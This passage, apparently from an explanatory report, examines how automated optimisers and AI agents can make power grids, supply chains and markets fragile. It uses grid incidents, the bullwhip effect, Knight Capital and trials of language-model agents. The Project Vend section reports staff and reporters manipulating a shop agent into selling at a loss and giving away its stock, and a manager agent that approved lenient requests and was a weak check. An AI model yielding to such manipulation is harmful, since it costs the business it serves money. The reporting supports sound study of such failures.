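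The third voltage dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours. Disconnecting after a set number of dips is sensible for a single site, because repeated dips suggest a problem that may continue, and cooling equipment is as sensitive to voltage as the computers are. But the same fault reached many sites at once, and because they used similar counts, they disconnected together.

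This time the grid coped easily. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which produce reactive power. NERC was concerned because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for such a large loss of demand.

The two-line N-1 example leaves out changes in demand, since losing one line there changes only the flow on the other. In Virginia, the failure of one line also led to the loss of more than a thousand megawatts of demand. A planner who tested only the loss of the line would have found the grid secure and missed the main effect.

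### When protecting each site endangers the grid

A site's protection is usually set to protect that site's own equipment. A solar plant disconnects at high voltage to protect its inverters, and a data centre moves to backup power to protect its servers. Neither is required to consider how disconnecting affects voltage or frequency elsewhere, so the grid can lose more generation or demand than it can withstand even when every site follows a reasonable rule.

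In Virginia in 2024, this happened because many sites responded to one external signal at almost the same time, whereas in Spain each disconnection raised the voltage, which triggered the next.

Both mechanisms appeared in a larger event on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power. The lost demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to leave the grid. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two waves combined. It was the largest event of its kind PJM had experienced, with a loss about two and a half times as large as in July 2024 or in a similar event in February 2025. Operators brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine of the 30 minutes allowed, and the grid suffered no major harm.

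### Ride-through rules and other remedies

A ride-through rule requires equipment to stay connected during specified disturbances. It sets how long a site must tolerate each voltage within a range. For instance, a rule might require a data centre to resume drawing grid power within a second of a voltage dip that lasts less than 150 milliseconds. All six faults in 2024 were shorter than 150 milliseconds. Batteries could still power the servers during the dip, so the rule would not expose them to the low voltage. However, the counting control would have to change, because it keeps a site off the grid after the voltage has recovered.

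In 2019, PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind, solar and other plants that connect through inverters, after some had disconnected during minor disturbances. Rules for data centres are still incomplete. In its January 2025 review, NERC asked grid companies to require models of how large customers respond to faults, to study how much demand a fault could remove, and to take this into account when setting automatic reclosing. It also called for agreements on how fast large customers may reconnect, since 1,500 MW reconnecting at once would itself disturb the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) introduced a second review, which covers crypto-mining sites that reduced their demand when the voltage dipped.

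None of this prevented the event in July 2026. Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, had ordered NERC to write enforceable reliability standards for data centres and similar customers. The first set is due by 31 December 2026 but won't include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. Until those take effect, data centres have no NERC ride-through standard to meet, although a grid company can set conditions when it connects a new site.

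The European expert panel recommended that Spain keep its network between 380 and 420 kV, automate its shunt reactors and have generators control voltage dynamically wherever possible. It also recommended that grid operators check generators' protection settings and that new rules require small solar installations to stay connected through brief high voltages. These recommendations are voluntary. The Spanish government has already introduced several measures to address some of the problems, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. EPRI reported in June 2025 that Spain's grid operator planned to start using renewable plants for voltage control in the last quarter of that year.

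Some Spanish plants could change their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching a piece of equipment on or off. The panel therefore recommends connection rules or controller settings that smooth rapid changes, and this applies directly to optimisers that trade power. A battery program responding to a new price might move from 0 to 100 MW in a second. A limit of 10 MW a minute would stretch that to ten minutes, so the owner would lose some revenue but voltage controllers would have time to respond.

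Staggered settings are another possible remedy, although neither the NERC review nor the panel's main recommendations set out a scheme for them. Suppose the 1,260 MW of data centres that left the grid at the third dip in 2024 had been divided into four equal groups, set to move to backup after three, four, five and six dips in a minute. Because no minute in that sequence contained more than four dips, only the first two groups would have left, about five seconds apart, and the grid would have lost 630 MW instead of 1,260.

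Staggered disconnection settings work less well when one disconnection causes the next. In July 2026, the second wave disconnected because the first had raised the voltage, and in Spain the disconnections were already spread over 21 seconds. If the first group is large enough to push the voltage past the others' limits, different settings only determine the order in which they disconnect. Operators then need wider ride-through ranges, or equipment that can lower the voltage before the next group reaches its limit.

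## Supply chains

A company can often cancel a mistaken purchase order the next morning, while a grid operator may have less than a minute to stop a cascading failure. Companies use supply-chain software for five main tasks.

| Job | What the software decides | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How much customers will buy | Treating a one-week promotion as lasting growth |
| Replenishment | When to reorder, and how much | Reordering goods that are already on their way |
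| Routing | Which carrier, port or road to use | Sending chilled goods through a port with no cold store |
| Supplier choice | Who gets the order | Choosing a cheap supplier that can't deliver in time |
| Purchasing | Which price and terms to accept | Accepting a price with a misplaced decimal point |

Each job uses the results of others. If a forecast is twice what it should be, the replenishment and purchasing software can work correctly and still buy twice as much as the company needs.

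### How supply chains differ from plants and grids

Nobody has authority over a whole supply chain, whereas one company usually runs a plant and a grid operator can disconnect customers in an emergency. A manufacturer often can't see how much stock its suppliers hold. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, which the startup HASH wrote for the British research funding agency ARIA, lists several reasons why suppliers may not share data, including contracts, immature technology and commercial interests.

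Physical limits also offer less protection. A supplier may accept an order that is ten times too large, whereas a pipe can't carry ten times its normal flow. Contracts set many of the limits that matter, such as minimum quantities, delivery dates and cancellation deadlines, and regulators set others. HASH points out that companies often can't move a medicine from one country to another, even when the two versions are chemically identical, because approvals and labelling rules differ. An optimiser that adds up the stock in every country could therefore miss a shortage in one of them.

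Feedback is also slow, but the company can often undo the decision at little cost until the supplier starts production or ships the goods. A plant can rarely do the same once it has mixed a batch of chemicals.

### The bullwhip effect

Small changes in what customers buy can cause much larger changes in orders further up the chain. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it can happen even when every company follows a sensible ordering rule.

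Suppose a retailer sells 100 crates a week and deliveries take two weeks. It forecasts sales by averaging the last five weeks, and each week it orders enough to replace what it sold and keep two weeks of forecast sales covered. One week it sells 140 crates. The forecast rises from 100 to 108, so the retailer needs 16 extra crates to cover two weeks, and it orders 140 + 16 = 156. Five weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, the forecast falls back to 100, and the retailer orders only 84. A one-week rise of 40 in sales made orders rise by 56 and later fall 16 below normal.

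Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large this effect must be. If sales in different weeks are independent, the lower bound is

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²,

where *L* is the lead time and *p* is the number of weeks in the average. Variance measures how widely a quantity swings around its mean. The retailer's order equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest week's sales, minus *L*/*p* times the sales *p* weeks earlier. Squaring the two multipliers and adding them gives the formula. It is a lower bound because the retailer may also adjust its safety stock, which adds to the swings.

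With a lead time of two weeks and a five-week averaging window, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so the variance of orders is at least 2.12 times the variance of demand after a single stage. Averaging over ten weeks lowers the bound to 1.48, but the retailer takes longer to notice a real change in sales.

The effect grows at the next stage. If a wholesaler with the same lead time applies the same rule to the retailer's orders, its orders have 5.12 times the variance of customer demand. If the retailer shares its sales figures and the wholesaler bases its forecast on them, the ratio falls to 3.88, which is still higher than the retailer's.

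### What a cap on order changes costs

A company can reduce these swings by limiting how much each order may differ from the last. Suppose the retailer may change its order by no more than 20 crates a week and carries any unmet need forward. It normally has 80 crates left at the end of each week.

| Customers buy 140 crates | Cap on changes | Largest order | Lowest stock at a week's end |
|---|---|---|---|
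| For one week | None | 156 | 40 |
| For one week | 20 crates | 136 | 40 |
| Every week from now on | None | 156 | 0 |
| Every week from now on | 20 crates | 180 | 20 short |

For the one-week rise, the cap spreads the extra order over several weeks and cuts the variance of orders around their normal level by about 30 percent, without causing a shortage. When the rise is permanent, the retailer is 20 crates short at the end of the third and fourth weeks. It then has to order 180 crates a week for two weeks to catch up, which is more than it would order in any week without the cap.

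The retailer can't tell from one week's sales which kind of rise it is facing. A buyer might know, for example because a new restaurant chain has just signed a contract. An order that hits the cap should therefore go to someone who can lift it.

### One purchase order, seven rules

A pump manufacturer uses 1,000 seals a week and normally orders 2,000 every two weeks at 4 euros each. Delivery takes two weeks. The company has 2,600 seals in stock and none on the way. At two in the morning, its optimiser proposes ordering 5,000 seals at 4.20 euros each, or 21,000 euros in total. The settings in the table are illustrative.

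| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers | Supplier and bank account on the company's list | Passes |
| Price check | At most 10 percent above the contract price | Passes, at 5 percent above |
| Maximum change | At most 50 percent more than the last order | Cuts the order to 3,000 seals |
| Spending limit | 15,000 euros a week for seals, over all orders | Passes, at 12,600 euros |
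| Minimum stock | At least 500 seals at all times | Passes, with 600 left when the delivery arrives |
| Hold on unusual orders | Anything above the maximum change waits for a buyer | Holds the other 2,000 seals |
| Cancellation window | Free cancellation for 12 hours | Lets the buyer cancel the 3,000 until 2 p.m. |

The buyer arrives at nine and finds that the software has loaded a sales file twice, which doubled the forecast. She rejects the 2,000 seals on hold. She could also cancel the other 3,000, but she keeps them because the surplus will last only a week and the next order can be smaller. If demand had doubled, the hold would have delayed the last 2,000 seals by seven hours.

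The minimum-stock rule exists because blocking an order can also do harm. If the software had rejected the whole order and nobody had noticed, the company would have run out of seals in the third week.

Spending limits have to cover all orders together, because an optimiser that may spend 15,000 euros on each order could spend 150,000 euros by placing ten. The price check should compare each price with the signed contract, because a check against the web page where the optimiser found the price would repeat any error on that page. The optimiser must not be able to add suppliers to the approved list, because a check against that list would then repeat the optimiser's own errors.

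If nobody reviews it, an order on hold is never placed, while an order with a cancellation window goes ahead. The window therefore offers no protection if it closes before the buyer starts work. Companies should use the cost rule for review to identify the orders where mistakes would be most costly, hold those, and rely on cancellation for the rest. Frequent cancellations also cost the supplier money, since it may already have ordered materials to meet demand that never existed.

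### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s that demonstrates the bullwhip effect. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week every player decides only how much to order. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players pay for holding stock and for filling orders late.

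In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles in a 25-week game to language-model agents. Customers bought four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Each model played the game 30 times. In the table, variation is the standard deviation of cost as a share of average cost.

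| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Even without extra training, Qwen-3 4B had costs 77 percent lower than those of student teams who had played the same game, and GPT-5 mini had costs 33 percent lower. These percentages are approximate, since they imply different average costs for the students, about 6,900 and 5,900 respectively. The models were small or no longer new, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

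Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences between runs came from the agents. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, but the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and the variation grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Sampling each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the model lacked a sound ordering policy and that its errors weren't just random.

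Long and colleagues capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped them from panic buying when they ran out of stock. Average costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, they report a saving of 3 percent in one section and 22 percent in another. The second section also reports a 45 percent fall in the highest cost. However, the researchers knew total demand in advance, which a real company never does. They warn that a loose limit gives little protection and a tight one can stop agents from responding to a real rise in demand.

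Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. The more advanced models did worse when they were also given five weeks of sales history and an analysis of its volatility.

Extra training worked best, but only when a single model learned from the costs of all four roles, as in the table. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no extra training. In a real supply chain, the four roles usually belong to different companies, which would have to share their cost data to get the better result.

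### Shops run by AI agents

The AI developer Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs tested an agent with real money and customers in Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's original instructions not to order much more than would fit, which was about 10 products per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in the inventory. This limit was only text in a prompt, so the agent could have ignored it. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

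Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now always see what the shop had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It had no access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes, but it made several changes at once, and staff were also tiring of pressing for discounts.

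Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, which made it a poor independent check. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

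The Wall Street Journal's newsroom also tested the shop later. Its reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs has since let agents run larger businesses to find out, it says, where they fail. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent running a San Francisco shop had only two parameters, to spend less than $100,000 and to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent still placed large unnecessary orders, which a limit on total spending can't prevent when they stay below it. By September 2026 the shop was losing money.

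The clearest ordering failures come from a café in Stockholm where Andon Labs put an agent in charge of supplies. According to the operator's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the agent bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that it also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

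A maximum order size would have blocked the napkin order, and a limit on the number of orders a week would have saved most of the delivery fees. The egg order needed a different check, such as a list of ingredients the café can use. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text its model can consider at one time. If so, the café needed a stock record outside the model, and software that checked each order against it.

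On some days the agent missed the bakeries' deadlines for ordering bread, and the café's staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Limits on purchases could not have prevented this. A minimum-stock rule could have caught the problem by checking an hour before the deadline whether the agent had ordered bread and, if not, sending a standard order.

These businesses are tiny, and their operators wanted to see mistakes. The failures show what can go wrong when an agent buys supplies, but not how often such failures would happen in a company with ordinary purchasing controls.

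### ARIA's gatekeeper

The rules for the seals check one order at a time, whereas ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to verify the AI controller itself before anyone relies on it. HASH calls this approach the gatekeeper concept. It has three main components. A world model simulates the consequences of each action, including the uncertain ones. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then produces a proof of how likely the controller is to meet the specification in the situations the model covers. Other software can check this proof.

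A post by Dei Vilkinsons of HASH, published by Ink & Switch, applies this to a delayed vaccine shipment that is getting too warm. The controller can let the shipment continue, pause it in a cold store, change its route or send replacement stock. It tries to minimise waste, delay, cost and the risk of running out. The safety specification is separate and says that the controller must never:

- deliver a batch that has failed its quality assessment or still needs one
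- choose an action that makes it more likely that the vaccine will get too warm or too cold
- divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one
- break the approved rules for handling and transport

Suppose the vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8°C, and the shipment reaches 9°C when it is an hour from a clinic that has run out of doses. Delivering it would score well on delay and cost, but the first rule is a hard constraint and forbids delivery until someone has assessed the batch.

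Even so, "never" has limits here. Vilkinsons explains that the proof certifies the rules only up to a small probability of failure, and it applies only to what the world model contains. If the model leaves out thermometer faults, the proof does not cover them. The rules can also conflict, as they did in the chiller trial. If a lorry's cooling fails in a heatwave, every available action may make the vaccine more likely to overheat.

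HASH spent 2025 on research and planned its first pilots for 2026, so its claim that safeguarded AI will make supply chains more resilient is still untested. HASH also sells a platform for this kind of work. Many of the benefits cited in the ARIA report are consultants' estimates for other projects, such as 10 to 20 percent more output from "smart manufacturing".

### What companies say they want

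The ARIA report's interviews are more informative than its forecasts. HASH conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. Some companies were working towards supply chains that detect and respond to disruptions with little human involvement, while others used AI only to draft minutes or summarise documents. Only a few had a staged plan for adopting AI.

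Many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term. They wanted to check, approve and change the AI's decisions before they took effect, but their tools often made editing difficult or impossible. When the software didn't explain a recommendation, staff often repeated the analysis by hand, so the AI added work even if it was rarely wrong. Planners also routinely corrected known errors in their existing software, such as forecasts that were consistently biased in certain markets or still distorted by the pandemic. Much of this knowledge was never written down, so replacing the planners with an optimiser would lose those corrections.

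HASH therefore puts automated action last in its six-step path to deployment. A company first brings its data together, documents how it makes decisions, and adds monitoring and then prediction. Next, the AI recommends actions that people approve or reject, and their answers help improve the world model. Finally, the company automates suitable decisions, with escalation for critical or highly uncertain cases.

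Pogna (2026) reached a similar position in *Agentic AI for Supply Chain Resilience*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology based on interviews and two focus groups. Practitioners in the first group listed what an agent would always or never be allowed to do. Agents that respond to disruptions could gather data from separate systems and take limited actions, with a person validating every critical step. The second group discussed using invented scenarios and simulated copies of the supply chain to prepare agents for events unlike anything in their data. The study collected opinions and did not measure how agents perform in a disruption. Pogna also compared the proposals with automation at Airbus and warned against copying aviation's rules directly, because aircraft have predictable control software and mandatory certification, whereas companies in a supply chain negotiate their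 terms with one another.

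## Does autonomy without such limits make systems more fragile?

An ordering mistake at one café stays at that café. Systemic fragility is the tendency of a connected system to turn a small or local disturbance into a large, widespread loss. The claim that autonomy without limits makes systems more fragile rests on five premises:

1. Optimisation removes slack that the objective doesn't value.
2. Automatic action spreads errors faster than people can respond.
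3. Optimisers with similar models, data or settings act together.
4. Optimisers err most in conditions unlike their training data.
5. Without limits and escalation, nothing stops a local error early.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and the fifth is false as it stands.

### Lost slack

Slack is capacity, stock or time that a system doesn't need on an ordinary day. Suppose a warehouse has a packing station that can handle 100 orders an hour on average. If orders arrive at random and packing times vary just as irregularly, the average number of orders waiting or in service is

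*N* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the utilisation, the share of capacity in use. At 80 orders an hour, *N* is 4 and an order takes three minutes to get through. At 95 orders an hour, *N* is 19 and an order takes twelve minutes. An optimiser that minimises labour cost per order, with nothing in its objective about delay, will prefer 95.

The lost slack matters more when something breaks. If a fault cuts the station's capacity to 90 orders an hour, the average number of orders at the station rises from 4 to 8 when 80 arrive each hour. With 95 arriving each hour, the backlog grows by five an hour until somebody intervenes.

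In *Assured Autonomy*, an article from operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) describe the same threshold in hospitals. A small rise in the number of patients, or in how ill they are, can make queues grow rapidly and errors spread from one unit to the next.

### Highly optimised tolerance

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle showed how optimisation can make a system robust and fragile at once. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest as a 32 by 32 grid in which each site is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one site, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of sites that still have a tree afterwards.

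In a forest planted at random, the yield rises with density until the trees form one large connected mass, then falls. Carlson and Doyle instead had a program add trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most. The program left lines of empty sites that served as firebreaks, and the patches of trees between them were smallest where sparks were most likely. The yield rose above 0.9.

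A smaller example shows the weakness of such a design. A forest has 500 trees in the north and 500 in the south, and 99 percent of sparks land in the north. The forester can build enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eleven patches.

| Layout | Average loss, sparks as expected | Average loss, sparks equally likely everywhere | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patches in the north, 1 in the south | 54.5 trees | 275 trees | 500 trees |
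| 9 in the north, 2 in the south | 57.5 | 153 | 250 |
| 11 equal patches | 91 | 91 | 91 |

An optimiser that minimises the expected loss chooses the top layout. If the pattern of sparks changes, that layout loses five times as many trees as before and three times as many as the layout with equal patches. Even if the sparks fall as expected, a single gap in the firebreak between the southern patch and one of the northern ones joins them into a patch of 550 trees and raises the average loss from 54.5 to 104.5.

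Carlson and Doyle call this combination highly optimised tolerance. Such a system withstands the hazards its designers planned for, but is hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. They name power grids and computer networks as likely examples, though they stress that the model doesn't realistically represent any particular system. Their results also count against a simple version of premise 1, because the optimised forests had much smaller fires on average than random forests, even at higher densities.

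Changing an optimiser's objective can also make it keep reserves. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) changed the objective in the forest model so that large losses counted more than in proportion to their size. The largest fires became much rarer, and on a grid of 128 by 128 sites the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion. The middle layout in the table makes a similar trade, halving the largest fire but losing three more trees on average.

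Newman and colleagues only conjectured that such designs would also cope better with flawed firebreaks and changes in the sparks, and they warned that the trade-off could be worse in other models. Still, their result suggests that the fragility comes from the objective rather than from optimisation itself. A grid operator that enforces the N-1 rule keeps its reserve however aggressively the optimiser cuts costs. Premise 1 therefore applies to slack that nobody has priced or required, which people often identify only after losing it.

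### Knight Capital

A well-documented example of premise 2 comes from finance, though it involved conventional software rather than an optimiser. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, which cost the company more than $460 million. The main source is the order issued by the regulator, the SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

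The software was a router that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped this function once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 the company installed new code that reused the signal that had switched on the old function. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

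When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to make it stop. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

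Knight had warnings and limits, but none of them could stop the router:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.
- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it.
- The main monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limits. It gave no automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
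- A control on order prices didn't apply to orders that had arrived before the market opened, which included all 212.

If the positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second. No person could have responded in that time, so only an automatic stop could have enforced it. Knight already used such stops for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

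Staff searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had received an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the regulator's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

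### When speed prevents failures

Automation also prevents failures that people are too slow to stop. Protective relays do this on every grid, and automatic control of the reactors might have done it in the Iberian blackout.

Learned or optimised control may add to these benefits. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) tested a computing cluster that changed its power use on request. The cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. It cut its consumption during a simulated surge in household demand, based on a televised football match, and responded to a replay of a 2019 disturbance on the British grid. Because these tests used simulated or replayed events, the cluster's ability to help a real grid in trouble is still unproven.

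Premise 2 is therefore too broad. A fast controller is dangerous when it can do serious damage before anything can stop it. A slower router would have given Knight's staff more time, but so would an automatic cut-off at $2 million, without losing the speed customers paid for.

### The same risk on a hundred sites

Suppose a grid has 100 sites of 15 MW each, and each site has a 2 percent chance of disconnecting during a disturbance. The expected loss is 30 MW whether the sites behave independently or identically. But if they behave identically, there is a 2 percent chance of losing all 1,500 MW at once, which is almost impossible if they behave independently.

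| | Independent sites | Identical sites |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 30 MW | 30 MW |
| Chance of losing nothing | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of losing 150 MW or more | About 1 in 29,000 | 2% |
| Chance of losing all 1,500 MW | Practically zero | 2% |

Losing all the sites at once would be a common-mode failure. Identical sites can also build up a misleadingly good record. A grid with identical sites loses none of them in 98 percent of disturbances, while a grid with independent sites usually loses one or two, so an operator who counted only incidents would rate the identical sites much safer.

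Real sites are rarely identical, but even a small shared risk can disconnect them all at once. If a setting that all the sites share causes one in twenty of each site's disconnections, the grid loses all 1,500 MW in about one disturbance in 1,000, or once every 20 years at 50 disturbances a year. In Virginia, similar settings for counting voltage dips were enough to disconnect many data centres together.

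### Cars that charge in the cheapest hour

Optimisers can also act together when nothing is faulty, because they respond to the same signal. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural German network with 99 connections and one transformer. In the main winter case, 30 percent of connections had an electric car, 30 percent a heat pump and 30 percent solar panels.

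| How the devices were scheduled | Peak load on the transformer, as a share of its rating |
|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 37.9% |
| Cars start charging at 18:00 or on later arrival | 137.6% |
| Cars start at random times around 18:00 | 78.5% |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253.2% |
| One program minimises total cost within a transformer limit | 102.4% |
| One program minimises the peak | 37.9% |

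The highest peak came from devices that each minimised their own cost, because they all chose the cheapest hours. About thirty car chargers at 11 kW and thirty heat pumps at 8 kW would together draw 570 kW, more than twice the transformer's rating of 250 kVA, so most of them were probably running at once. The voltage at the end of the longest line fell to 87 percent of its nominal value, below the permitted minimum of 90 percent.

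Hein and colleagues chose large, identical heat pumps because they would synchronise easily, so the 253 percent figure is a stress case, not a forecast. A more basic problem is that the prices were historical and didn't change when thousands of cars started charging.

Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, argues that this assumption exaggerates the danger. If electricity costs 40 euros at 1 a.m. and 45 euros at 2 a.m., cars that charge at 1 a.m. push up that hour's price. Once it reaches 45 euros, other cars can charge at 2 a.m. for the same price.

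Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had an electric car that charged and discharged according to the price. Peak demand on the local network rose by 260 percent, after allowing for the extra electricity the cars used, when prices did not react to the charging, but by only 5 percent when they did. Of the 38 earlier simulations Hirth reviewed, 34 left out this reaction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

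Hirth's result also assumes that electricity retailers anticipate when their customers' cars will charge and bid accordingly, and he mentions anecdotal evidence that they don't yet do so. If a neighbourhood has many more electric cars than the national average, their charging can overload its transformer without moving the national price much. Five of the six field studies in the review found new peaks, although few people in those areas owned electric cars.

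A responsive price can therefore keep optimisers from all acting at once, but many shared causes have no such correction. When one data centre's dip counter switches it to backup power, that doesn't make other sites any less likely to switch.

### Language-model agents in markets

Researchers have raised a similar concern about trading agents built on the same few language models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that shared behaviour can leave a part of the agents' combined action that doesn't average out. A standard formula shows why. If each of *n* agents makes a decision with variance *σ*², and every pair of decisions has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

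*σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With no correlation between agents, the average of 100 agents has 1 percent of the variance of a single agent. With a correlation of 0.3, it has about 31 percent, and adding more agents cannot bring that figure below 30 percent.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such agents, warns that similar models may adopt similar strategies and then all sell at once. It calls flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes, mechanistically plausible. Because this is a claim about what could happen, it supports premise 3 less strongly than the events on power grids do. The survey also mentions circuit breakers, an existing safeguard that halts trading when prices move too sharply.

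### Conditions outside the training data

The forest example also supports premise 4, since the layout with the lowest expected loss did worst when the sparks changed. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that training generative AI rewards accuracy in typical cases and tends to smooth away rare ones, whereas safety depends on what happens when demand surges, sensors degrade or several things fail together. Their article is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

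Short trials are a poor test of premise 4. Suppose an optimiser saves 100 euros on each of 364 ordinary days and loses 50,000 euros on one unusual day. Over the year it loses 13,600 euros, but a 30-day trial has a 92 percent chance of missing the unusual day and showing savings of 3,000 euros.

People and fixed rules also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, as the 2003 blackout showed. Premise 4 therefore supports the fragility claim only if there is evidence that optimisers do worse than whatever would replace them. The research factory in Darmstadt provides some, since its learned program did worse than the old rules in a three-day test outside the simulator. The distillation column at ENEOS is evidence against the claim, because its program ran through large seasonal changes without a reported failure.

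Dai and colleagues recommend choosing decisions by their worst case over a range of plausible conditions. In symbols, the designer picks the policy *π* that achieves

min over *π* of max over *P* in 𝒫 of E[loss under *P*],

where 𝒫 is the set of conditions under consideration. If the forester considers it possible that sparks will be equally likely everywhere, this rule picks the eleven equal patches from the table. They lose 91 trees on average instead of 54.5 if nothing changes. If the share of sparks in the south might only rise from 1 to 3 percent, the middle layout is best, with a worst-case average of 61.4 trees against 63.5 for the top one. The answer depends on the conditions the designer thought to include, so the method reduces the problem of unforeseen events without removing it.

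### Tight coupling

An error does more damage if each part of a system depends closely on the others. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow calls this dependence tight coupling and lists its signs: processing can't wait, the steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. A power grid shows most of these signs. A supply chain with a month of stock shows few, but an optimiser that cuts the stock to two days couples the companies more tightly.

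A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each failure causes *m* further failures on average. If *m* is below 1, the average total, including the original failure, is

1/(1 − *m*).

The total is 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. At 1 or above, a failure can spread until it runs out of parts to affect. As with the packing station, a small loss of slack does little harm at first but a great deal when *m* is near 1. Real failures don't spread with a constant *m*, so the formula is only a rough guide.

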